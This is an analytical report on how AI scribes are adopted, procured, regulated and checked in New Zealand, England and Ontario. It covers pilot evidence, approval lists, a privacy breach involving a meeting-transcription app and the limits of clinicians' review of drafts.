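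In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance for organisations that lists seven elements of responsible use, including continuing quality checks, staff training and voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. Blinded reporting matters most when doctors use AI tools privately, because reporting an error may mean admitting to using an unapproved tool. No survey has measured how often fear of discipline keeps doctors from reporting, but the Swedish doctors described their unapproved tools freely to a polling company that had promised them anonymity. A hospital that wants to hear about such errors will probably have to promise that doctors who report them won't be punished for using the tool, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ban.

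## AI scribes in New Zealand general practices and hospitals

By March 2026, Health New Zealand, the agency that runs the country's public hospitals, had supplied an AI scribe to emergency departments nationwide. That same month, one of its managers threatened staff in another service with discipline for writing notes with ChatGPT. Many general practitioners (GPs), who mostly work outside the hospitals, had already been using scribes they chose themselves for at least two years.

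### From conversation to clinical note

Heidi Health's *Data Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) describes how the scribe in New Zealand's hospitals works. The software transcribes the conversation, keeping track of who is speaking, and a clinical note is generated from the transcript. The note follows a template, which the clinician can write. The software can also draft referral letters and explanations for patients. The clinician then corrects the draft and copies it into the patient's record. Each step can go wrong:

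| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Recording | The microphone misses anything nobody says aloud and picks up talk about other patients |
| Transcription | The software mishears an accent, a local expression or a word of te reo Māori, the Māori language |
| Drafting | The language model leaves out, invents or changes a detail |
| Checking | The clinician skims the draft, or no longer remembers the conversation well enough to correct it |
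| Copying | The note goes into the wrong patient's record |

Clinicians have to describe an examination aloud for the scribe to include it in the note. One GP told researchers that when a patient pointed and said "I've got pain here", the GP replied "oh pain in the right upper quadrant?" so that the software would record the location. In emergency departments, colleagues also interrupt staff to discuss other patients. Sylvia Boys, vice-president of the senior doctors' union, said in RNZ's *AI scribe tool being used in emergency departments* that the software could have trouble separating one patient's details from another's.

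An AI scribe can write a wrong note even from a perfect transcript. In RNZ's *AI scribe tool rolled out to emergency departments* (2025), the bioethicist Angela Ballantyne described a patient who had first felt a symptom "in the morning". The scribe wrote "every morning", changing a single episode into a recurring one, and the doctor noticed only on a second reading.

Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the draft looks wrong. The clinician has to remember what the patient said, and memory fades quickly in a busy department. Benjamin Pearson, chief medical officer at the hospital that piloted the scribe, praised it for letting staff see three or four patients in a row and write up the notes later. Emergency staff often worked that way before, from memory alone, so a draft is probably an improvement. But the longer they wait, the less able they are to notice what the draft left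 out. Some scribes also erase the recording before anyone has checked the transcript, so the clinician can't listen again.

### GPs choose for themselves

*Using AI scribes in New Zealand primary care consultations* (Ballantyne, Style and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 197 people working in primary care, 88% of them GPs, conducted in February and March 2024. Of those who answered the question, 70 (40%) had experience with a scribe, nearly all with Nabla. Only 53, or 27% of all 197 participants, had used one with a patient.

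Creative HQ, which advises government agencies on innovation, later described the result as 40% of the country's GPs. The survey can't support that claim because the researchers recruited volunteers through a professional newsletter, social media and email, which made people with strong feelings about scribes more likely to reply.

Most users liked what they had tried. Of the 58 who listed advantages, 46 said they had to multitask less, 43 said they saved time, and 43 said they had better rapport with patients. About half of the users estimated that using a scribe in every consultation would save them between 30 minutes and two hours a day. Others found that correcting a note took as long as writing one. One GP thought the tool "was great at first" but spent as long making its notes shorter and better organised as they had spent on notes before.

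Only 35 users (59%) said they asked patients for consent, usually with a sentence or two at the start of the visit, and 41 (66%) had read the product's terms and conditions. What GPs told patients about data security ranged from "encrypted" to "probably similar risk to using Gmail". GPs who hadn't read the terms couldn't tell patients accurately where the recording went, so some patients' consent was probably not well informed.

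Some respondents worried that scribes could affect clinicians' reasoning. One used typing "to think through and avoid missing important questions", and another knew colleagues who had given up scribes because they did much of their thinking while writing. If that is common, a scribe could weaken a GP's judgement even when the note is accurate. The survey collected only opinions, so it could not test this. A test would need to compare the same GPs' decisions with and without the software.

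Many GPs thought that talking through an examination made them more open, but Ballantyne and colleagues cite American research in which parents were more likely to demand unnecessary antibiotics when doctors described a child's physical signs aloud.

GPs who distrusted the notes could stop using the scribe. One did so after finding that invented details were frequent and "often quite subtle". Being able to stop is an advantage of clinicians choosing their own tools, but when a GP stops without reporting why, others don't learn about the scribe's faults.

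Use has grown since then, though the later surveys count different things. *Half of practices already use artificial intelligence tools, survey shows* (Forbes) reported an undated survey with 304 respondents, in which 52% of general practices used AI of some kind. Ballantyne and colleagues cite a figure of 68% of respondents from early 2025. In November 2026, *Survey finds GP practices embracing AI amid safety, privacy concerns* (Green, 2026) reported that staff used AI at 95% of nearly 80 practices in ProCare, the country's largest primary health organisation. That figure covers any AI tool and any member of staff, so it isn't the share of GPs who use a scribe.

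In ProCare's survey, more than 40 respondents used free versions of clinical scribes and just under 40 used paid ones. ProCare's chief executive, Bindi Norwell, strongly recommends that practices always use paid versions because they are more secure, and Health New Zealand doesn't allow its own staff to use the free ones. The cost of paid versions, which more than a fifth of respondents named as a concern, is probably part of the reason many GPs use free ones.

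### Tuhi, the hospitals' own scribe

In September 2023, Health New Zealand (Te Whatu Ora) banned staff from using tools such as ChatGPT for clinical decisions, advice to patients or patients' notes (McBeth, 2023, *Te Whatu Ora advises against using Generative AI in health*). Its AI advisory group expected that safe uses might well emerge, and within weeks the group had seen a demonstration of AI scribes.

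Early in 2024 the agency started building its own scribe, Tuhi, with Awa Digital, a Māori-owned company. Jon Herries, who managed the work, explained why to the health minister in *Use of AI-created Clinical Documentation* (Herries, 2025). Clinicians were keen on scribes, but the terms of the free ones suggested that their makers would use New Zealanders' data to develop models and other products. He also doubted that overseas companies would ever have enough New Zealand customers to bother with local accents and everyday Māori words.

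Tuhi went live in September 2024. By February 2025 it had cost about $150,000 in payments to suppliers, plus staff time, and 52 clinicians had used it for 403 notes, an average of fewer than eight each. Herries thought getting clinicians to change their habits was a bigger barrier than the technology. Tend, a chain of general practices that had built its own scribe, had similarly reported that some clinicians got real value from it while others found it hard to accept.

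Tuhi was designed so that clinicians could rate each note out of five and the team could feed good and bad examples back into the tool. The app kept the recording, which the health complaints commission thought would help to resolve complaints faster and more amicably. Herries told the minister that research had identified a risk that clinicians would fail to correct the model's mistakes, and said the agency would evaluate the app before deciding whether to expand it.

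Creative HQ writes that Health New Zealand pulled Tuhi early after technical issues, and that an in-house project couldn't match Heidi's scale. Tuhi produced so few notes that it could hardly have shown how often clinicians miss errors.

By April 2025 the minister, Simeon Brown, had asked officials to endorse scribes for hospital staff. Whittaker and Hopley (2025) replied in *Ambient Scribes* that if clinicians signed up with vendors individually, the agency would be unable to monitor compliance, negotiate a national price or evaluate the results. This is a good argument for a central purchase, but it applies equally to GPs, who were signing up individually with nobody able to evaluate the results.

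In July the advisory group endorsed two products, Heidi and iMedX, and excluded their free versions. Staff still needed local approval to buy either product (McBeth, 2025, *Two AI medical scribes endorsed by Health NZ*). Three months later the hospitals had a national rollout of one of the two.

### One extra patient per shift

The rollout rested largely on a pilot in the emergency department at Hawke's Bay, where ten clinicians used Heidi for two months. They were four resident doctors, four senior doctors and two nurse practitioners (McBeth, 2025, *AI tool boosts ED productivity in Hawke's Bay*). On average, each saw one extra patient per shift. Brown cited that figure in the National Party's *AI scribe to speed up emergency care for patients* (2025) and announced that "based on this success" the agency had bought 1,000 licences.

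Chance is one reason for caution, though perhaps not the main one. If a clinician normally sees about 12 patients a shift, random variation alone would often change their average by more than one patient between the 15 shifts before the scribe and the 15 after. For the average of ten clinicians, the margin of error is about 0.8 of a patient either way, so a gain of one would probably not be due to chance. But that calculation assumes that shifts are independent, and a busy fortnight affects everyone in the department at once.

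The published accounts describe no comparison group, which makes it harder to rule out the effects of other changes during the pilot. An emergency department's workload depends on how many people arrive, and resident doctors get faster with experience whether or not they have a scribe. If the ten volunteered, they were probably keener to use a scribe than their colleagues. Hendrix Health, which introduces Heidi to New Zealand organisations, also supported the pilot.

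The average also covers wide differences between clinicians. Pearson said some of the resident doctors and nurse practitioners were seeing three or four extra patients. If three of the ten each saw three more per shift, the other seven averaged about one extra patient every seven shifts. The gains may be concentrated among junior staff and people who type slowly, who could have been given the first licences.

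The pilot's other headline figure is hard to reconcile with this one. Heidi Health said the average time spent on notes fell from 17 minutes per patient to four. For 12 patients, that would free more than two and a half hours a shift, enough to see several more. Either the real saving was smaller, or clinicians spent most of the saved time on something other than extra patients. They apparently used some of it to go home earlier, since RNZ's *AI scribe cuts after-hours admin in hospital EDs, trial finds* (2025) gives an 81% fall in after-hours paperwork. eHealthNews.nz reported a fall of "up to 81%", which describes the best result, not the typical one.

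Hawke's Bay then extended the scribe to 12 outpatient clinicians and asked each to see four more new patients a month in return. The request is modest, but checking notes also takes time, so the extra appointments give clinicians slightly less incentive to reread drafts.

Ballantyne objected that the pilot, which she understood to have covered eight clinicians, lacked the depth needed before a national rollout. An error is more dangerous in an emergency department than in a GP's surgery because patients can be critically ill and several people write in the same notes. She pointed out that a new drug would have to pass set stages of testing. She asked the government to monitor the rollout and publish the results, but did not ask it to stop the rollout.

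Clinicians were divided. Kate Allan, who chairs the New Zealand faculty of the emergency doctors' college, felt much safer with a scribe when called away from one patient to another, but insisted that doctors check the notes. Boys called scribes useful but said old computer systems often kept staff from using them fully. Ben Gray, a former GP who teaches at Otago University, worried that patients who feel overheard will tell their doctors less, and said hardly anyone had asked patients what they thought.

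*1250 ED clinicians nationwide using AI-powered scribe* (McBeth, 2026) reports that by 1 March 2026 every emergency department had the scribe and 1,250 clinicians were using it. The minister cited new survey results from Middlemore Hospital in Auckland. After a month, 80% of surveyed staff there said the scribe made them more productive or efficient, and 84% said it improved their experience and wellbeing during a shift. These answers don't show that patients were seen sooner, and the minister gave no count of errors.

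### What randomised trials found

In a trial published in 2025, researchers at UCLA Health in Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Nabla, a Microsoft scribe or no scribe for two months. Nabla cut note-writing time by about 10% compared with no scribe, while the Microsoft scribe made no clear difference. Doctors with either scribe scored somewhat better on measures of workload and burnout.

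At UW Health in Wisconsin, 66 clinicians got an AI scribe in random order over 24 weeks. They reported less exhaustion and spent roughly half an hour less a day on documentation.

The fall from 17 minutes to four in Hawke's Bay is a cut of about 76%. The UCLA doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits, which diluted the effect, but even if the whole saving came from those visits, the cut in each would be roughly a third. A gap that wide suggests that how the pilot was done explains much of the New Zealand figure. Some of the gap may be real, because emergency departments differ from clinics, Pearson said that nurses in Hawke's Bay had previously written their notes by hand, and scribes have probably improved since the trials.

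The trials agree better with New Zealand's claims about wellbeing. Pearson said that staff in Hawke's Bay rated their burnout at six out of ten before the scribe and three after. The Australian article *GPs’ AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025) cites research on 186 clinicians in which the share reporting burden fell from 52% to 39% after a month. Some improvement seems fairly well established, but its size is uncertain even in the trials, because clinicians know whether they have a scribe and those pleased with a new tool may rate their whole working day more favourably.

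Evidence on AI scribes' errors is limited everywhere. Doctors in the UCLA trial said that notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and there was one report of mild harm to a patient. These are only the errors that doctors noticed. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises an observational study that found a modest saving in time and longer notes. Some New Zealand GPs had complained about long notes, which take every colleague longer to read.

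Health New Zealand could have run a trial like Wisconsin's at little extra cost. After the pilots in Hawke's Bay and Whanganui, it had 14 more emergency departments to supply with scribes. If it had randomised the order and recorded waiting times and patients seen per shift, it could have compared the departments that had started with those still waiting.

### The Rotorua memo

In March 2026 Health New Zealand said it had caught staff using free AI tools to write clinical notes. A senior manager sent a memo to all mental health and addiction staff in the Rotorua Lakes district, warning that anyone who used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for this would face disciplinary action.

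The rule behind the memo bars staff from using free tools for any clinical purpose. They may not have one draft a note and then copy it out by hand, even after removing the patient's details. Removing those details deals with much of the privacy problem, so the agency must also be concerned about accuracy and accountability. A note that a nurse retypes looks like any other, so a colleague reading it has no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote it.

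The Public Service Association, a union with more than 95,000 members, replied in *Threats Won't Fix Health NZ's AI Problem, Investment Will*. Its national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, accepted that Health NZ must regulate AI carefully, but said staff were turning to free tools because they were under enormous pressure. She said threats would "drive the practice underground" and make people afraid to ask for help. She also blamed government cuts to the teams that run hospitals' computer systems.

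The timing supports the union's argument for investment over discipline. That same month, Health New Zealand was still working on approval for more than 1,000 further Heidi licences, mostly for mental health teams. Emergency staff already had an official scribe, while most mental health staff were apparently still waiting for one. A union can be expected to make this argument, though, and nobody has tested whether the memo changed what staff do. The agency also has good reason to be strict, since mental health notes are among the most sensitive records a hospital holds. The memo might have worked better if it had told staff when they could expect a scribe and whom to ask in the meantime.

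The written guidance was not much help either. In March 2026, Health New Zealand's web page for staff, *Generative AI and large language models*, still listed Google's Bard as a current example, two years after Google had renamed it. The page told staff not to use language models for clinical decisions, but further down it listed the endorsed scribes, which run on language models. The two are consistent if writing a note doesn't count as making a clinical decision, but the page didn't explain this.

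### Who checks the note and who answers for it

| | GPs' own scribes | Heidi in emergency departments | Free chatbots in hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse | The GP, at any time | Apparently each clinician, since the agency supplied licences and announced no duty to use them | Everyone, as the agency forbids their use |
| Patient's consent | 59% of surveyed users sought it in 2024 | Required, and patients can decline | No data |
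| Checking | Left to each GP | The clinician reviews the draft before copying it | Left to the user |
| Errors reported | No data | No published count | No data, and a report would admit a breach |
| Who answers for errors | The clinician | The clinician | The clinician, who also risks discipline |

Since March 2026, doctors in general practices and hospitals have had the same rules on consent. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) requires doctors who record a consultation with a scribe to obtain informed consent and document it. Consent can therefore be audited, for instance by counting how many Heidi notes mention it. The 59% from 2024 is too old to show what GPs do now, and there is no equivalent figure for the hospitals.

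The Council also expects doctors to check AI output "as far as is reasonably practicable", and they remain responsible for the result. This is a weak oversight standard for an emergency department, where doctors may be able to check drafts on a quiet morning but not at midnight. It also doesn't specify how soon after the consultation a doctor should read the draft, which matters a good deal for catching omissions. A hospital could set its own time limit, with an exception for emergencies.

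Buying centrally gave Health New Zealand the means to hold the vendor, Heidi, to account, but it has been slow to use them. In *Heidi Health Model Residence* (Marcus, 2026), a member of the public quoted a security assessment in which the agency had been "unable to confirm where this model resides". An answer was due by February 2026, when the rollout was nearly complete. In May, Health New Zealand (2026) replied that the model was in Sydney and that Heidi had promised to move it to New Zealand when it could.

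The agency had also committed to reviewing its privacy assessment of Heidi every 12 months, according to the same requester in *2026 PIA Review for Heidi Health* (Marcus, 2026). When the review fell due, Health New Zealand (2026) replied that there was no new version, but that it was choosing a panel of approved scribes and would require every supplier on it to pass a new privacy assessment. These lapses are fairly minor, and they are public only because a national agency has to answer such requests. A patient whose GP uses a free scribe would have to rely on the GP having read the terms.

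Nobody can yet compare how often wrong details enter patients' records under each route. Researchers would have to check a sample of notes against recordings of the consultations, with the patients' permission. The agency could have done this with its own scribe, Tuhi, which kept its recordings. Allan said the information Heidi collects "gets deleted after it's been used". This protects patients' privacy but leaves the hospital and any patient who disputes a note with nothing to check the note against.

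## Approved lists for AI scribes in England and Ontario

New Zealand's health agency bought one AI scribe for its emergency departments and left GPs to choose their own. England and Ontario took a middle course by setting up approved lists from which hospitals and practices pick a product. Clinicians in both places were using scribes before either list existed, so each list had to draw staff away from unchecked tools, which makes patients safer only if someone has checked the listed ones.

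### England orders the NHS to stop

NHS England first published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* on 27 April 2025. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the guidance directed NHS organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. Makers register devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

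Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes a letter of 9 June 2025 in which Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, told NHS bodies that some non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice". According to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025), he ordered them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with non-compliant suppliers immediately. The trust, practice or individual clinician would be liable for using those suppliers' products.

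Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), written by a local committee that represents GPs, lists the main conditions a practice had to check:

- The maker had registered the scribe as a Class I device if it summarised medical information, and as at least Class IIa if it produced diagnoses, management plans, referrals or calculations.
- The supplier met NHS standards for security and data protection, and specialists had tested its defences.
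- The scribe worked with NHS computer systems, and the supplier had evidence of its benefits in the kind of NHS service that would use it.
- The practice had done its own clinical safety and data protection assessments.

A GP practice would struggle to do all this. Each deployment needs a clinical safety officer, a registered professional with special training. SSLMCs, another body that advises GPs, said it was unrealistic for every practice to appoint one, and that the highest level of training cost £475 and had few places. It suggested asking the integrated care board, the regional body that plans NHS services, to fund one GP to do the job for many practices. But many boards could not yet give consistent help.

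Even a practice that tried to comply might not have found a suitable scribe. Essex LMC wrote in January 2026 that access to compliant scribes was uneven across the two main GP records systems, because the NHS had been slow to approve some suppliers' connections. NHS England had told clinicians to stop using tools they found useful, but it did not have a list of alternatives until seven months later. Nobody has published a count of how many clinicians stopped.

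### Suppliers that certify themselves

On 16 January 2026 NHS England opened a registry of 19 scribe suppliers, announced in *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). By July the *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30. "Self-certified" means that each supplier declares that it meets the standards and submits its evidence. NHS England checks only that the submission is complete. Its current *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* states that NHS England does not endorse any supplier on the registry. Each hospital or practice has to satisfy itself that the product is safe.

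Suppliers originally needed at least Class I registration to join the registry, but makers certify that themselves too. A scribe could therefore get onto the list without NHS England or the regulator testing whether its notes were accurate.

The registry still saves work. Essex LMC had drafted a letter for practices to send to each supplier, asking, for example, how long it kept recordings and whether it used patients' data to train AI. Suppliers can now put much of this evidence in one place for every buyer.

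NHS England leaves the harder work to the organisations that buy scribes. It expects each one to keep a hazard log, audit notes regularly, check that the scribe works with different accents, and collect its own monitoring data independently of the supplier. Many trusts struggled to produce even basic figures on their chest X-ray software, and a GP practice has far fewer staff for such monitoring. Suppliers must still follow the rules during pilots, which NHS England limits to four months.

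Some regions are choosing a scribe for all their clinicians. Robinson (2026) reports in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* that NHS England Midlands has picked Heidi, which supplies New Zealand's emergency departments, as its sole supplier. A regional buyer could afford monitoring that a single practice could not, but clinicians in the Midlands will probably have much less choice than the 30 names on the approved list suggest.

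### Most scribes stop counting as medical devices

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published a ruling that removed a central part of the June 2025 test. In MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the regulator explains that software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The maker's instructions, labels and advertising establish that intention, whatever technology is inside. The MHRA gives nine examples:

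| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises a consultation | No |
| Sorts what was said into lists, such as current medications | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
| Summarises, and offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
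| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |
| Drafts a report from test results and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

Software that summarises has the same function as software whose maker claims it guides diagnosis. A maker can't avoid regulation with a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if it makes medical claims elsewhere.

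In June 2025, NHS England told practices to stop using non-compliant scribes, including any that summarised consultations without Class I registration. The regulator reads the same 2002 regulations as not requiring registration for such scribes, so any practice that dropped one only because it was unregistered had no legal need to. NHS England revised its guidance to ask for registration "as applicable" and kept its other conditions on safety, security and data protection.

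HSJ (2026) had reported a month earlier that the change would be a major departure from NHS England's policy. The Auditor General of Ontario had cited England's registration rule as an example of good practice 11 weeks before the ruling.

Makers of Class I devices certify their own products, so the ruling removed less checking before a scribe reaches the clinic than it might seem. The bigger loss is in oversight after release. Device law requires makers to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but it doesn't require makers of exempt scribes to do either.

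Reporting of problems was already weak, however. HSJ found that the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems, had received five reports about scribes in 12 months, covering wrong information, files that failed to save and patients' consent. Experts thought the true number of problems was higher, and that many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found such errors. HSSIB, the national body that investigates patient safety, has since opened an inquiry into scribes in hospitals and expects to publish in summer 2027, according to its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*.

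Doctors' main objection is that a scribe does more than record. The Royal College of Physicians argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that scribes select which details are important enough to include, and that those choices can influence a diagnosis. The college is right about how scribes work, though Class I registration never involved an outside test of those choices. The college also expects that clinicians and trusts will bear more of the responsibility for errors. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the ruling's clarity.

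Clinicians can also change what an exempt scribe does. NHS England warns that a user's instructions can make a scribe produce output beyond its intended purpose, for instance if a GP writes a template that asks for possible diagnoses. The MHRA doesn't automatically treat such misuse as giving the product a new purpose, but it expects makers to design against it. A practice could therefore be using an approved scribe in an unapproved way without knowing it.

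In a joint letter to the NHS on the day of the ruling, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA put the duty of oversight on hospital boards. They said boards should make sure that staff review what a scribe writes, that someone monitors the risks, and that contracts let the hospital audit the supplier, including when the supplier updates the AI model. These demands are sensible, but a hospital that signed its contract earlier may have to renegotiate to get audit rights.

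### A recording that nobody in the meeting chose

A breach involving an unapproved tool occurred in Ontario before the province had an approved list. On 23 September 2024, liver specialists at a hospital there held an online meeting about their patients. Otter.ai, an app that transcribes and summarises meetings, joined and recorded it. A doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023 had installed the app on a personal device in September 2024.

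The app emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the people on the invitation. The list had 65 names, though some of them later said they had never received the email. The recording covered seven patients, with their names, diagnoses and treatment. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) traces the failures:

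| Safeguard | How it failed | What the hospital did or the commissioner's office advised |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use only their work email | The doctor had joined the meeting group with a personal address, against hospital policy | Tell staff more clearly to use only hospital devices for work |
| People who leave lose access | The organiser left the doctor on the invitation for 15 months | Check that leavers lose access at once, including to calendar invitations |
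| The host controls who enters | The app joined through the link, without notice | Make hosts approve each participant |
| Staff know the risks of AI tools | The doctor's privacy training, in 2021 and 2022, had not covered them | New training and a revised policy |
| The hospital recovers the data | It told the doctor to ask Otter to delete the recording, and the doctor didn't reply | Ask the company directly and immediately |

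The breach is not a clear case of either clinician adoption or a top-down rollout. A former employee installed the app, and the people it recorded had neither chosen it nor been able to refuse it. They found out only because the app emailed them a summary. If it had emailed only the former employee, the hospital might never have known.

The hospital also blocked Otter and similar sites on its network. This could stop staff from opening them at work, but it probably would not have kept out an app that joined an online meeting from outside. An approved list would not have stopped the recording, since the hospital had never bought the app. Simple controls on who enters a meeting would have done more to prevent it. The hospital reported the breach on 17 December 2024, 12 weeks after the meeting, and wrote the same day to the five patients who were still alive.

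### How a scribe could pass with no points for accuracy

Ontario's list opened in April 2025. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors after a two-stage competition. In the first stage, vendors declared that they met the basic requirements. In the second, they received points in several categories and needed 371 out of 530 to get onto the list. The Auditor General of Ontario published the scores:

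| Category | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy, legal controls and bias | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Format and templates | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor's presence in Ontario, including factors such as the location of its headquarters, counted for 30% of the points, while accuracy counted for 4%. Accepting the standard contract without changes counted for more than two and a half times as much as accuracy.

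No category had a minimum score. The pass mark was 371, and a vendor with zero for accuracy could still earn 510 points. The average approved vendor would have passed without its accuracy points, with a score of 393. A vendor could also have passed with zero for accuracy, security and bias controls, because the other categories were worth up to 407 points.

A vendor with no presence in Ontario could earn at most 530 − 159 = 371 points, exactly the pass mark. Supply Ontario set no formal minimum for local presence, but such a vendor would have missed the list if it had lost a single point on anything else.

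These sums show only what the rules allowed. The published averages don't show whether any approved vendor scored zero for accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's view that it should give more weight to accuracy, security and bias, arguing that the two stages together had weighted them appropriately. But the first stage relied on vendors' own declarations, so it added little independent checking. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future.

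Security checks were also loose. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and five supplied no assessment of threats and privacy risks, although all 20 declared that they had these documents.

### Two simulated consultations

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then compared the scribes' notes with the recordings, and found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors:

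- **Invented content (9 vendors).** Some notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or stated that the doctor had found no masses.
- **A wrong drug (12 vendors).** The note named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- **Missing mental health details (17 vendors).** Key details were absent from at least one of the two notes, and six vendors had such gaps in both.

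All the vendors worked from the same two recordings, so one drug name that was hard to make out could account for most of the drug errors. Two recordings are too few to give an error rate for any product or to show that scribes get the drug wrong in 60% of notes.

Two notes are also too few to show that a scribe is safe. A scribe that made a serious error in half of its notes would still produce two clean ones a quarter of the time. Vendors didn't have to demonstrate their systems live. They created the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Because a language model can write a different note each time, a vendor could have run the same recording repeatedly and submitted the best result, which would have made its product look better than it was. There is no evidence that any vendor did this, and the number of errors in the notes suggests that any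 who tried gained little.

### In defence of the list

The test is old for this kind of software. Vendors produced the notes before the list opened in April 2025, and their scribes have probably improved since. But approval went to the vendor, and the yearly reports Supply Ontario has promised to collect cover security, not the accuracy of notes. Repeating the test with new recordings would be cheap and would show whether the scribes have improved.

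Health care organisations in Ontario may choose a scribe that isn't on the list, so the list doesn't force a poor product on anyone. But a buyer may reasonably assume that an approved scribe's notes have passed a demanding test, and so have less reason to test them itself.

People can also ignore an optional list, as the auditor found among Ontario's civil servants, who had one approved chatbot, Microsoft Copilot Chat. Between April and August 2025, it accounted for 6% of their use of popular generative AI sites, and the rest went to unapproved ones. Civil servants are not clinicians, and a scribe that connects to patients' records has advantages over a free chatbot, but the figures suggest that approving a tool doesn't by itself draw staff away from the others. Copilot's use later rose to about 23,000 people a month, after the government ran more training sessions.

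The most important safeguard is that doctors review every note. OntarioMD, which helped run the competition, issued guidelines for checking drafts, and in England users remain responsible for approving whatever a scribe writes. In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England suggests ending letters with a line stating that a professional has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it.

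### How much safety a review provides

A doctor who knows the patient can catch many errors. A wrong drug should stand out to the doctor who prescribed the right one a few minutes earlier, and so should a blood test that nobody ordered. Missing details, the most common fault in the Ontario test, are harder to notice from memory, and automation bias makes a doctor less likely to look for them. The Ontario evaluators could check the notes against recordings.

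Review can also weaken as scribes get better. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 5% of notes, and a GP who sees 30 patients a day catches 80% of the errors. The scribe makes 1.5 errors a day, and 0.3 get into the record. A newer version makes errors in only 1% of notes, but the GP, who now rarely finds one, catches only half, so 0.15 a day get into the record. Although the scribe makes a fifth as many errors as before, the number that get into the record has only halved. The numbers are invented, but they show why a maker can't assume that review will remove a fixed share of errors.

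The MHRA tells makers to reduce risks first through design, then through other protections, and only then through warnings, which it ranks as the weakest method. An instruction to check the draft depends on the user's attention just as a warning does. Yet the MHRA's examples of exempt products generally rely on the clinician's review to keep errors out of the patient's record. This may still be reasonable for a tool that replaces typing, since doctors' own notes also contain errors and omissions. But nobody has shown that reviewed drafts are at least as accurate as the notes they replace.

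Tim Cooper, a GP and the clinical safety officer at the scribe supplier Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read drafts critically. Training might well help, but the argument suits a supplier because it makes users responsible for catching errors. According to The BMJ's *AI scribes*, critics of the MHRA's ruling objected that doctors have had no training in judging these products' accuracy. The GPs Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*, share some New Zealand GPs' worry that scribes take away the thinking doctors do while writing notes. Training doctors to review drafts may not restore that thinking, and Gooch has stopped using a scribe.

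The auditor recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note, and Supply Ontario agreed to see whether this was feasible. A confirmation button would establish who is accountable, but a tired doctor can press it without reading the note. The software would help more if it also recorded how long the draft was open and what the doctor changed, though a quick approval may only mean the draft was good.

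A better test of both the scribe and the reviewer is to compare signed notes with recordings. Patients in an Imperial College London study asked for such audits and spot checks, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds*. NHS England makes these checks harder by advising organisations to delete recordings and transcripts once a clinician has verified the summary. But it allows them to keep recordings where there is a clear justification, such as monitoring the tool's performance, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

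If a checker compared 100 randomly chosen notes with their recordings and found no serious errors, the true rate of notes with serious errors would very probably be below 3%. Listening to the recordings would take about 17 hours at ten minutes a consultation. That is a lot for one practice, but a region that has picked a single supplier could do the check once for all its practices and repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.
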